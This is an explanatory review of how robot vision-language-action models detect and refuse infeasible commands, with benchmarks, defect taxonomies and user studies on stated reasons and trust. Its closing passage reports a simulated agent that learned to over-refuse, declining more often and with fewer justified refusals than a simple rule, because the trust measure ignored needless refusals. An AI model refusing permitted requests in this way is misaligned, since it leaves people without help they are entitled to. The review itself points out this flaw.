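# How robots refuse commands they cannot carry out, and how their refusals and stated reasons are tested

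## How a robot comes to act on a command it cannot carry out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs a robot's movements. Most work on VLAs concerns a single arm with a gripper, fixed at a table or kitchen counter, that picks things up, opens drawers and turns knobs. A defective instruction is one that the robot cannot validly carry out in the present scene. For example, a person may ask for the red mug when the only mug on the table is blue, ask for a bottle that somebody has already put away, ask for a motion that the arm's joints do not allow, or say something that is not a command. One useful response is a refusal, in which the robot withholds the commanded movement and signals that it is doing so, along with a stated reason such as "there is no red mug here".

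An ordinary VLA given a command it cannot carry out moves the arm anyway, and quite often completes some task that nobody asked for. The causes are the way these models produce movement, the recordings they learn from, and tests that for years gave nobody a reason to notice the problem.

### From a sentence to a movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes how an open model, from a group at Stanford, Berkeley and several other laboratories, turns a command such as "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" into motion. The group started from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text. Two image encoders convert small patches of a camera image, 224 pixels square, into lists of numbers. A small network then converts those lists into the format in which a language model receives words. The language model, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters,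 takes the patches and the instruction together and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

In a VLM, the next token would be part of a written answer. The OpenVLA team replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary with movement values, so the model outputs a motion instead. Each action consists of seven numbers. For the LIBERO simulator, *VLA-OS* (2025) lists them as three changes in the gripper's position, three changes in its orientation (roll, pitch and yaw), and one value that opens or closes it. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal steps and outputs one token per number. If the gripper usually moved between 2 cm left and 2 cm right in a single action, each step would be about 0.16 mm wide. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second until the bottle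 stands on the cabinet or time runs out.

Many newer models replace the 256 steps with a module that generates continuous values, and many output several actions at once. The policies in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) produce eight actions, and the arm executes all eight before the model receives another picture. This made the robot faster and more successful, but the model cannot correct a bad first action until the arm has finished all eight.

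The policy is the part of a system that outputs the movements, and in OpenVLA it is the whole system. It can hold still by outputting zero for every change in position and orientation and leaving the gripper as it is, but it cannot explain why it did so. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*, call ordinary VLAs "deaf" and "mute" because they take typed instructions and output only motion.

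A robot that explains its refusals must produce language as well as movements. Engineers can place a VLM in front of the policy to screen instructions, or train one system to produce both. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RationalVLA* that training a VLM on robot recordings often destroys its language abilities. Testers therefore have to establish early whether a system produces language. If it doesn't, they can check whether the arm stayed still, but there is no stated reason to check. If it does, they have to check the words and the arm separately, because a robot can announce a refusal and keep moving.

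### What the demonstrations leave out

VLAs learn by imitation. A human operator steers the arm through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until, given the recorded images and the instruction, it outputs what the operator did. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the quantity to minimise as the average, over all recorded moments *t*, of

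L( π(o≤t ; T), a_t )

Here π is the policy, o≤t is everything the robot has observed up to time t, T is the task, a_t is the operator's movement, and L measures how far the policy's output is from that movement. Every term in the average contains a movement that somebody made while doing the task, so a task that nobody could do contributes no terms.

Cleaning the training data removes most of the remaining stillness. The OpenVLA team found that every demonstration in BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings, began with an action of all zeros, and that a policy trained on the raw recordings frequently output zeros too and froze. Dropping the first step of each demonstration stopped most of the freezing. RT-2-X, a larger closed model whose developers had not cleaned the data in this way, froze so often that the team used its second most likely action instead of its most likely one.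 For LIBERO, the team deleted every "no-op", a step with almost no translation or rotation and no change in the gripper, and *VLA-OS* follows the same recipe. Both pipelines also replay each demonstration in the simulator and discard the failures, which removed 307 of 2,000 recordings for OpenVLA.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that the resulting training data contain no case in which the policy should hold still. To learn refusal, a policy would need examples of an impossible command paired with a still arm, and the demonstrations had none even before the deletions. The deleted steps were pauses within tasks that the operator could do and was doing. A policy that learned from them would freeze at arbitrary moments, as the OpenVLA team saw.

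### Tests in which every command is possible

Three simulated test beds come up again and again in work on refusal.

LIBERO, from Liu and colleagues, contains 130 tasks in kitchen and tabletop scenes, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Most VLA studies use four groups of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the things to pick up, Goal varies what the robot should do while keeping the objects and layout fixed, and Long requires several steps. An episode ends in success when all of the task's logical conditions, such as On(A, B) or Open(X), are true.

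In *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured blocks. There are 34 tasks in four versions of the desk. The main test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions, and the robot receives the next instruction only after it completes the current one.

*RLBench* (James, Ma and Arrojo, 2019) offers 100 hand-designed tasks, from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it. Motion-planning software generates the demonstrations, so their number is unlimited.

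None of the three set out to test refusal, and CALVIN's designers deliberately excluded impossible commands. They allowed only sequences that the robot could complete from the starting state, which ruled out, for example, "close the drawer" followed by "place in drawer". The training labels also describe only things that had already happened, because the labelling program searched recordings of people playing with the desk and attached an instruction wherever a recognisable task had just been completed.

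The standard score on such benchmarks is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task it was given. Current policies do well by this measure. Jang and colleagues ran six models on the ordinary LIBERO-Goal instructions and recorded success rates between 75.5% and 96.0%. However, the score does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that holds still, one that tries the task and fails, and one that completes a different task all score zero. This omits some detail when the command is feasible, but when the command is defective, every response scores zero because success is impossible. If the bottle named in a command is missing from the scene, a model that refuses perfectly gets the same score as one that sweeps everything off the table.

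### Grasping at air

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what a robot arm does when a command is impossible or meaningless. Their example is the LIBERO task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they swapped the dressing for a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm still moved to where the bottle normally stood and closed the gripper on air. When they restored the bottle and changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path as before, grasped the dressing and tried to put it in the basket.

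These demonstrations cover single cases and give no rates, but a further experiment supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the policies repeat memorised movements. When they moved the target object more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0, another widely used VLA, dropped to zero, and the arm kept reaching for the old location. A LIBERO test episode has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the training task, and the starting positions differ only slightly. A policy can therefore score above 90% by replaying the movements it learned, and the ordinary test does not show whether it also detects that the bottle is gone.

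### When the scene gives the task away

The result with random letters raises the question of why a policy that received an instruction with every training example did not learn to depend on the words. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on images with the instruction blanked out. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, this vision-only model succeeded 44.6% of the time. The same kind of model with language did only slightly better, at 47.8%.

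They repeated the exercise on LIBERO:

| LIBERO group | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene goes with one task, so a model can identify the task from the picture. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the vision-only model scores about as well as it would by picking one at random.

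Lian and colleagues put the mechanism in terms of probability. Write *v* for the image, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the action. By Bayes' rule, the policy that best fits the data is

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The term p(a | v) describes what the arm usually does in a scene that looks like this, and the fraction corrects it for the particular instruction. If the image alone determines the instruction, knowing the action doesn't help predict the instruction. The two probabilities in the fraction are then equal and the correction disappears, leaving only the usual movement for the scene. Given the image, the information that instructions and actions share cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. This limit is zero bits with one task per scene and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, with ten equally common tasks. In the second case, using the words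 can improve the model's predictions during training.

This accounts fairly well for the salad dressing case, because a scene with one bottle missing still looks very much like the training scene, where the usual movement is to reach for the dressing. Lian and colleagues trained their vision-only models without language, so their results show that a model can score well on these tests without words, but not that a model trained with words ignores them. There is good evidence that such models do use the words to some extent. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Pugacheva, Moskalenko and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant phrases of seven to ten words to valid LIBERO commands, for example "the gloomy weather matched her tired and melancholy" before the wine-bottle instruction. These phrases would not affect a policy that ignored language, but OpenVLA's success on the Goal tasks fell from 77.5%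 to 18.9%. Its success fell less on the Object tasks, from 87.3% to 56.2%, because the scene alone shows what to do. π0 showed the same pattern, falling from 91.5% to 44.8% on Goal and from 97.5% to 84.9% on Object.

The choice of scene therefore matters when designing a refusal test. In a scene with one familiar task, a robot that acts on an impossible command may have ignored the command entirely. In a scene with several possible tasks, as in LIBERO-Goal, the robot needs the instruction to choose between them. This alone will not make it refuse, because the demonstrations teach it to select a task from the instruction but not to decline one. Jang and colleagues found that two policies that reliably switched tasks when the instruction changed still moved on every impossible instruction.

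### Refusal arrives in 2025

Research on navigating robots had already dealt with instructions that do not match the surroundings, but such work on robot arms began in mid-2025. In June, Song and colleagues released RationalVLA, a model that can output a reject signal instead of an action. They also released a benchmark that puts a defective instruction at the start of each chain in CALVIN, from which Mees and colleagues had filtered out impossible commands. In August, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, presented Instruct-Verify-and-Act, which answers in words and can propose an alternative. They built it on nine RLBench tasks to handle false premises, which are assumptions in an instruction that are untrue of the scene. Their motive, according to their project page, *IVA*, was that most VLAs treat every request as feasible. In October, Wang and colleagues presented ELLSA,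 which listens and speaks while it moves the arm. They tested it in LIBERO on four kinds of defective instruction adapted from RationalVLA: a visual property that nothing in the scene has, an absent object, a movement the arm cannot make, and an unrelated or nonsensical command.

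## Sorting defective commands into types

ELLSA's four types of defective commands differ in cause. Recognizing each cause takes a different kind of knowledge, so a robot may catch one type reliably and miss another.

Wang and colleagues define a visual defect as a reference to a colour, texture, surface or shape that does not exist in the scene. For example, "Pick up the red mug" has a visual defect when the only mug is blue. The robot has to recognise the mug, see its colour and connect the two. In one of the paper's illustrations, ELLSA refuses a command about a plate and correctly identifies the actual plate's colour.

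A semantic defect is a reference to an object that does not exist in the scene, such as an apple when the table has none. To detect one, the robot needs to know what is present, and a single image doesn't always show this because an absent object looks the same as one that is out of sight. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written directions through buildings, tests them with instructions to find objects that don't exist, and they have to explore before they can conclude that the object is missing. A camera above a table usually captures the whole scene at once, but it can't see inside a closed drawer.

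A command has a motion defect when it requires a movement that the arm's structure or joints make impossible. In a trial with a real arm, Song and colleagues gave the command "put the watermelon into the yellow bowl" when the watermelon was out of the arm's reach. The watermelon was there and the words made sense, so the robot could detect the problem only if it had information about how far its arm extends.

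The out-of-context type covers commands that are completely unrelated, illogical or nonsensical. Song and colleagues give the example "translate the whispers of the desk into Morse code". The robot has to recognize what counts as a task, which it can often do from the words alone. The type also includes speech that was never meant as a command. Jang and colleagues tested policies on "the sky is blue" and "nice to meet you", which a microphone might pick up from a nearby conversation.

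### From six types to four

RAMA (Rational Manipulation), the benchmark that Song and colleagues released with RationalVLA, sorts defective commands into six types: visual, physical, semantic, motion, safety and out-of-context. The visual type covers colour, texture and surface. The physical type covers shapes and sizes that nothing in the scene has, as in "lift the red triangle block".

For four of the six types, the label shows which kind of word a program replaced in a valid CALVIN command. A new adjective gave a visual or physical defect, a new noun gave a semantic defect ("push the red computers to the right"), and a new verb gave a motion defect ("tie the red block"). Labelling is easy because the type is already known when the edit is made, but this method is less useful for sorting a log of what people actually said to a robot.

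Wang and colleagues moved shape into the visual type and left size out of all four of ELLSA's definitions. A command to lift "the large bowl" when every bowl is small therefore fits none of them. The visual type seems the natural choice, since the robot judges size by looking.

They also dropped the safety type. RAMA's examples of it include "insert the red block into the LED socket" and "overturn the desk to create more space on the floor". Leaving such commands out of a test of impossible ones is reasonable, because a dangerous command may be easy to carry out. In the RAMA prompt for this type, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o both for commands that the robot could not execute and for commands that were "executable by the robot but inherently unsafe". If a test mixes the two, nobody can tell from a refusal whether the robot noticed an obstacle or applied a rule about harm. Safety matters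 at least as much as feasibility, but it should be tested separately.

### Eight categories and four conflict families

Two benchmarks from 2026 sort defective commands differently. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs that plan for a robot. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs photographs with commands and assumes the robot has a gripper and a camera but no other sensors. It has eight categories.

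Four of the categories concern the target. A command has a missing referent when the object it names is not there, and an ambiguous referent when several objects fit the description. Its intent is underspecified when it lacks necessary details, as in "move that over there" when nobody is pointing. Its intent is subjective when the right action depends on taste, as in "hand me my favorite drink".

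Three more types concern execution. Physical infeasibility covers actions that break the physical or spatial limits of the scene, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Missing capability covers commands that need a sense or movement the robot lacks, such as "Does the orange smell bad?" Contradictory instructions make demands that nobody could meet at the same time, such as handing over a block without touching it.

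The last category is false premise, a term Yeke and colleagues use narrowly for a command whose goal has already been reached, such as "turn off the monitor" when the monitor is off.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested VLAs in LIBERO on four families of conflict. An instruction-internal conflict lies entirely in the command's wording. In an object-grounding conflict, the robot cannot match a named object or destination to anything in the scene. In a spatial-relation conflict, the objects are all present but not arranged as the command assumes. In a physical-feasibility conflict, the objects are present but do not allow the requested interaction.

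Hou and colleagues also give a formal definition of a defective task. Write *x* for the instruction, *E* for the scene and *s₀* for its starting state. P(x) is the set of conditions that the instruction assumes or requires, W(E, s₀) is the set of relevant facts about the starting scene, and C(E) is the set of physical limits on what a robot can do with the objects. A task is in conflict when no feasible sequence of actions from s₀ satisfies every condition in

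P(x) ∪ W(E, s₀) ∪ C(E)

A contradictory command can't be carried out in any environment because its own requirements conflict. Other commands fail only because of the environment. A command may require an apple that is missing from the scene at the start, or it may require something the environment doesn't allow, such as fitting a keyboard into a cup that is too small for it.

The table sets the four schemes side by side. A dash means that no definition in the scheme clearly covers the case.

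| What is wrong | ELLSA | RAMA | RoboAbstention | ConflictVLA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of that kind has the colour, texture or surface | Visual | Visual | Missing referent | Object grounding |
| Nothing of that kind has the shape | Visual | Physical | Missing referent | Object grounding |
| Nothing of that kind has the size | – | Physical | Missing referent | Object grounding |
| The object is absent | Semantic | Semantic | Missing referent | Object grounding |
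| This arm cannot make the movement | Motion | Motion | Missing capability | Physical feasibility |
| No robot could do it | Motion, going by an example | Motion, going by examples | Physical infeasibility | Physical feasibility |
| The robot lacks the necessary sense | – | – | Missing capability | – |
| The words are nonsense or unrelated | Out-of-context | Out-of-context | – | – |
| The action is dangerous | – | Safety | – | – |
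| The target is unclear or a matter of taste | – | – | Ambiguous referent, underspecified intent, subjective intent | – |
| The command contradicts itself | – | – | Contradictory | Instruction-internal |
| The objects are not arranged as the command assumes | – | – | – | Spatial relation |
| The goal is already met | – | – | False premise | – |

Missing objects and physically impossible actions are the only types that appear in all four schemes. RoboAbstention and ConflictVLA-Bench treat a command that names the wrong colour as a case of a missing object, and neither has a type for nonsense commands.

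### What ELLSA's types leave out

An ambiguous command differs from an impossible one because it gives the robot too many valid actions instead of none. If three wooden blocks lie on the table and somebody says "move the wooden block", moving any one of them satisfies every condition in Hou and colleagues' definition, so there is no conflict. This is probably why the schemes built around impossibility omit ambiguous commands, but a robot in a home will inevitably receive them.

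There is some evidence on how often people leave out information a robot needs. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed videos of indoor spaces to 50 people and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot. The researchers judged that the robot should decline to answer 32.4% of them. Some of these could refer to several objects ("What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with more than one) or depended on taste. Others required the robot to open something, asked for information that the video did not contain, or assumed something false. Because the figure combines all these causes and comes from questions, it doesn't measure how common ambiguous commands are, but it does suggest that they are too common for a test to safely ignore.

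Contradictory commands might just about fit ELLSA's out-of-context type, whose definition includes "illogical" commands. But "give me the block without touching it" is a recognisable request about a real object, so a robot that filters out gibberish could easily accept it.

Some commands are defective because they assume a false spatial relation. If the apple is in a bowl, "take the apple off the plate" is defective because it assumes that the apple is on the plate, but "put the apple on the plate" is not, because it makes that the goal. Hou and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They also separate false spatial relations from missing objects, because the robot can find both the apple and the plate but has to check the relation between them.

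The mildest case is a command whose goal is already met. If the monitor is already off, a robot satisfies "turn off the monitor" by doing nothing. The command counts as defective only if we read it as assuming that the monitor is on. A useful robot would mention that the monitor is already off, but doing nothing is harmless.

The label "false premise" means different things in different papers. Yeke and colleagues use it only for commands whose goals are already met. Hsieh et al. (2025) apply it to commands that refer to absent objects or conditions, and *VLN-NF* applies it to absent targets. Wu and colleagues have a category called "false presupposition", and their example is a question about a teddy bear that isn't on the bed. A 90% score on "false premises" could therefore reflect quite different abilities from one paper to another.

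### A procedure for assigning a type

The benchmarks mostly fix a command's type when they create it. Somebody who starts from the command and the scene can instead work through these questions in order:

1. Do the words ask for a physical action on a material object, however vaguely? If not, the command is out-of-context.
2. Could all parts of the command hold together? If not, it is a contradiction.
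3. Is there an object of every kind that the command names? If not, the defect is semantic.
4. Does an object of that kind have the colour, texture, shape or size described? If not, the defect is visual.
5. Are the objects arranged as the command assumes? If not, it contains a false spatial relation.
6. Does the command leave only one reasonable choice of target and destination? If not, it is ambiguous or underspecified.
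7. Is there still something to do? If not, the goal is already met.
8. Can this arm do it from where it stands? If not, the defect is motion.

The first question answered "no" determines the command's main type. The order matters because most of the questions make sense only after the earlier ones are answered. Nobody can say what colour a mug is if there is no mug, or whether a plate is in reach without knowing which plate. Any later question that still makes sense may reveal another defect, which is also worth noting. A command that gets a "yes" to all eight questions can serve as a feasible control, a command the robot can carry out that a tester includes to catch needless refusals. Whether the action is dangerous is a separate question to ask of every command.

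Suppose a robot arm with a two-finger gripper stands at a table. It can reach a blue mug, a green bowl with an apple in it, a white plate, a black plate and a lamp, which is off. A yellow sponge lies at the far end of the table, out of reach.

| Command | Problem | Type | One of ELLSA's four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red mug" | The only mug is blue | Visual | Yes |
| "Put the banana in the bowl" | There is no banana | Semantic | Yes |
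| "Put the sponge in the bowl" | The sponge is out of reach | Motion | Yes |
| "Teach the bowl some geography" | This is not a physical action | Out-of-context | Yes |
| "Leave the apple where it is and bring it to me" | The two demands conflict | Contradiction | No |
| "Take the apple off the white plate" | The apple is in the bowl | False spatial relation | No |
| "Pass me the plate" | The two plates differ | Ambiguous target | No |
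| "Turn off the lamp" | The lamp is already off | Goal already met | No |
| "Put the apple on the black plate" | None | Feasible control | – |

Small changes to the set-up would change two of these labels. With a longer arm, the sponge command would become feasible, even though the picture of the table would stay the same. If both plates were white and otherwise identical, either would do, and a robot that refused to choose would annoy the user.

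A tester using only ELLSA's types would probably call "take the apple off the white plate" semantic, because no apple on a white plate exists. The semantic score would then mix two skills, recognising objects and checking where they are.

### The green mug and the solid table

Suppose someone at the same table says "pick up the green mug", but the mug is blue and the bowl is green. Read literally, Wang and colleagues' definitions don't count this command as defective, because the scene contains a mug and something green. The definition of a visual defect works only if it refers to a property that the named object lacks.

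With that repair, the procedure classes the defect as visual, because a mug is present but isn't green. The speaker may still have meant the bowl and used the wrong noun. RAMA's record of the edit shows which word was changed, but for a real command only the speaker can confirm what was meant. RoboAbstention and ConflictVLA-Bench avoid the problem because both would class the command as one where the robot cannot find the object described. The label has little effect on how a grader should mark the stated reason, since "There is no green mug here" is true and rules the command out whichever type the tester chose. The choice does affect the scores for each type, but a test designer can avoid having to make it by ensuring that nothing else in the scene has the missing colour.

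Impossible movements are harder to classify. ELLSA defines motion defects by the structure and joints of the robotic arm, but in its example the model correctly responds that it cannot pass through solid objects, and no change to the arm would fix that. RAMA has the same problem with "tie the red block", because even a person with two good hands could not tie a solid block.

Commands of this type can be divided by whether a better robot could carry them out. A robot with a longer arm could reach the watermelon, but no robot could pass through a table. Yeke and colleagues make roughly this division between missing capability and physical infeasibility, although their infeasible items all involve an object too large for its container. The distinction matters when judging the robot's stated reason, because "My arm is too short" is a good reason for leaving the watermelon but not for refusing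 to pass through the table.

Jang and colleagues' list of impossible actions mixes different kinds of commands. "Eat the cream cheese" is impossible for an arm. "Cut the cream cheese in half" depends on whether a knife is available. Many arms could physically carry out "Throw the bowl at the wall", and the better objection is that nobody should do it. This mixture matters little for their study's narrower purpose of seeing whether a policy starts moving, but a test that asks the robot for a reason would need to separate these cases.

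### Absurd commands and commands with several defects

*IVA*, the project page for Instruct-Verify-and-Act, divides false premises by plausibility. A request is "in-domain" if it names a plausible but absent object, such as "open the middle block" in a scene with drawers. Clearly infeasible requests, such as "open the top elephant", are "out-of-domain".

The elephant command fits two of ELLSA's types. It is semantic because it names an object that isn't there, and out-of-context because it is absurd. Under the procedure above, it is classed as semantic because opening is a physical action and an elephant is a material object. This is a convention, and someone could reasonably choose out-of-context instead, but two people are more likely to agree on whether an elephant is present than on how absurd a command is.

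A command that names a missing object may have other defects, which can be found by imagining that the object is there. If a banana were on the table, the robot could pick it up, so "pick up the banana" has one defect. "Open the top elephant" has at least two, because the robot couldn't open an elephant even if one were present. The supposedly plausible "open the middle block" is also defective, since a solid block doesn't open either. A grader should accept any stated reason that is true and enough to rule the command out, such as "there is no elephant" or "elephants don't open".

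More than half of RAMA's training items (7,313 of 14,253) are mixed, meaning that they have several defects because Song and colleagues' program replaced more than one part of the command. Each of the 159 test items has a single type, so the test scores do not separately measure how a model handles mixed commands.

Some commands have fewer separate defects than they seem to. In "push the orange computer", the colour doesn't matter if there is no computer. But "tie the orange block" has two independent defects when the only blocks are red, blue and pink, because the robot couldn't tie a block even if one were painted orange.

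Hou and colleagues handle this more systematically by dividing each conflict family into four levels, based on whether a command has one or several steps and one or several conflicts. They assign a command to a family by the primary source of the problem. At the third level, with several steps and one conflict, the type label doesn't determine whether the robot should carry out the part it can. For example, the robot may be able to put the apple on the plate but unable to find the banana that it should move next.

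A tester can easily add a second defect by accident. Jang and colleagues describe their impossible actions as naming objects that are present, but one of them is "wash the plate in the sink", and the LIBERO kitchen has no sink. If a policy holds still, it may be responding to the missing sink, the impossible washing or both, and the tester cannot tell which. It is therefore better to start with commands that have a single defect and add mixtures later as a separate group.

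### How many types, and sorted by what

The main reason to use few types is sample size. RAMA's test set has 20 visual items and 18 physical ones. If a robot refuses 18 of 20 commands, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate is about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to rank most models. If it refuses 72 of 80 across four such types, the interval narrows to about 81% to 95%. Fine divisions also leave some types with few commands. RoboAbstention has 1,250 commands with missing referents but only 50 that are physically infeasible. Annotators will also disagree more often when the types are similar.

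Sorting defective commands into many types can reveal failures that an average would hide. The six main models in Yeke and colleagues' study declined 41.3% of commands with a missing referent but only 2.6% of those with an ambiguous one. The researchers put both types in a group called reference grounding, and a single score for that group would have hidden the difference.

It is better to label each command with a narrow type and report results under broader ones, because researchers can later merge shape, size and colour into one visual score but can't split that score if its items have no finer labels. ELLSA's types work reasonably well as headings for a report on impossible commands. However, they are too broad for labelling individual records, and a test meant for homes needs at least one more heading for unclear targets.

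Other researchers sort commands by how they want the robot to respond. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, classify commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. A robot should carry out a clear command, ask about an ambiguous one and explain why it cannot carry out an infeasible one. In their example, somebody says "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. The command is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. It is ambiguous for a massage robot and may be infeasible for a cleaning robot.

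Jang and colleagues go further and say the robot should not start in any of four cases: absent objects, impossible actions, nonsense, and vague requests such as "do something". *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for picking up and moving objects, similarly groups absent objects, empty instructions and the bare description "object", because none of them gives the robot a unique valid target. In all three cases, the policy still lifted something in about 65% of episodes.

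Sorting by response works for a policy that cannot speak, and a command with three defects still needs only one label. It also keeps attention on what the user experiences. Its weakness is that the right response is partly a design choice. When the only mug is blue, "pick up the red mug" could justify a refusal, a question or an offer of the blue mug, and two sensible teams could choose differently even if they agree on what is wrong with the command.

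A test that grades stated reasons needs to label the cause of each defect, so that the grader knows which fact makes the command impossible. The tester should label the desired response separately for each command, because defects of the same type can call for different responses. A missing banana and a missing bottle of heart tablets are both semantic defects, but offering the nearest substitute is helpful for the banana and dangerous for the tablets.

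## Choosing whether to refuse, ask or offer an alternative

Song and colleagues use two runs on the CALVIN desk to illustrate what a robot gains by refusing. Both runs open with a command about an orange block, but the desk has no orange block. In one run, RoboFlamingo, a VLA that the researchers had trained to output no action in such cases, lifts the red block instead and puts it in the cabinet. The next command, to lift the red block from the table, is valid, but the block is no longer there. The robot runs out of time, and the run ends after 76 seconds with a failure at the first valid task. In the other run, RationalVLA outputs its reject signal, the red block stays where it was, and the robot finishes all the remaining tasks in 48 seconds.

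This is a single pair of runs with two different models, and RationalVLA is also better at ordinary tasks, so the times don't measure the value of refusing. A broader comparison also suggests that refusing helps. 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy without a VLM, completed the first valid task in 65.2% of chains when no defective command preceded it and in 43.7% when one did. Some of that drop may come from the extra training it received on defective commands before the second test. But an arm that acts on an impossible command also rearranges the objects that later commands depend on, which refusing avoids.

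RationalVLA's training replies use the template "Sorry, I can not" followed by the command. This protects the scene but doesn't tell the user what went wrong, so they may well ask for "the orange cube" next.

### What a reason adds

When a robot explains a refusal by saying "There is no orange block on the desk," the user learns which word of the command to change. If the user can see an orange block there, they also learn that the robot's vision is at fault. A reason such as "that shelf is too high for me" saves the user from asking for anything else on the shelf.

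The best-developed work on helping users correct a command predates VLAs. Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built a system that takes instructions in ordinary English and explains which of them a robot cannot achieve. Lignos, Raman and colleagues extended it in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*. The program translates the instructions into logic and looks for a controller guaranteed to satisfy them all. If there is none, it can remove the requirements one at a time and include in the explanation only those whose removal makes the rest achievable. Given "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera", the explanation contains the two kitchen instructions and omits the camera. A stated reason for refusing a single command should likewise include only what makes the command impossible.

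Lignos and colleagues also had 14 people direct a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue game. The players gave 628 commands. The researchers analysed 559 of them, and the system understood 94.1% of those. When it answered "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk", players switched to "go" or "move", and all 14 finished the game. No player received a refusal without an explanation, so the study doesn't show how many would have found the right verb anyway. The study tested whether the system understood commands, while the explanations of conflicting instructions appear only in worked examples.

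*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) makes the comparison that this study lacks. Non-experts watched a robot fail at picking up and placing objects, then chose a fix. They made significantly better choices when the explanation included context than when it covered only the failed action or when there was no explanation. With a mug, the difference would be roughly between "I could not pick up the mug" and "I could not pick up the mug because the kettle is in front of it". A reply that only repeats the command after "I can not" is closer to the first.

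Researchers could test whether a robot's reasons help people by using the design of *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021). Participants first watched three videos of the robot succeeding. They then saw six failures without explanations, one for each cause, and had to name the cause and suggest a solution. In the last stage they repeated the task, with explanations for everyone except the control group. The first round of failures provides a baseline for each person, and the control group shows how much people improve through practice alone.

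A robot can show its physical limits through movement. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, worked with tasks in which the gripper gets stuck, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy or opening a locked cabinet. When the gripper is stuck at point x_f but should have reached x_d, their program keeps it at x_f and searches for a motion that shifts the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction x_d − x_f. With the heavy cup, the hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, much as a person's might.

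They showed videos of five such tasks to 120 people online. Half saw these motions, and half saw an arm that repeated the failing action. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the second. The first group ranked the true cause of the failure 1.98 out of five on average, and the second ranked it 3.02. When participants compared the two robots, they also found the expressive one more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it. The comparison was weak, though, because no group heard the robot simply say that the cup was too heavy. As the researchers acknowledge, the method can't express problems of perception, and there is no sensible way to mime lifting a mug that isn't there. Testers who count any movement as a failure to refuse would also mark these motions wrong.

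The evidence that reasons help people catch a robot's mistakes is thinner. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a small humanoid robot to check five conditions before accepting a command:

- whether it knows how to do the task
- whether it is physically able to
- whether it can do it right now
- whether its social role obliges it to
- whether the action would violate a norm

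In their demonstration, the robot stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. It replies that it can't, "as there is no support ahead". The person promises to catch it, the robot accepts this, and it walks when told to again. If the robot had only said "no", the person would have had to guess what to promise. The stated reason could also have let someone who saw solid floor ahead correct the robot. But the explanations were hand-written, and neither this demonstration nor the user studies above measured how often people spot a perception error from a stated reason. A stated reason can also mislead people. A user who believes a false "there is no red mug here" may search other rooms for a mug that is in front of the camera.

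### How people react to a robot that declines

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky command. In one, a supervisor asks it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants saw one of three randomly chosen responses: the robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and proposed something safer, such as fetching a dolly. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.84 for obeying, 6.11 for the concerned refusal and 6.20 for the refusal with an alternative.

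People clearly preferred a robot that refused a dangerous command to one that obeyed it. The results don't show that the explanation or the alternative made people trust the robot, because no robot in the study simply refused. All the commands were risky, so nobody rated a robot that refused something harmless. Refusing to fetch a banana that isn't there may earn much less trust than a refusal involving an overloaded crate.

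Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation in which software agents learn when to refuse. They warn that over-refusal erodes trust, but the simulation can't test this because its trust formula has no penalty for needless refusals. Simulated trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal and falls after a harmful outcome. One trained agent refused 19.2 times per episode, compared with 10.6 for a simple rule that refused above a fixed level of risk. A smaller share of the agent's refusals were justified (78% compared with 91%), but its average trust was 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the rule.

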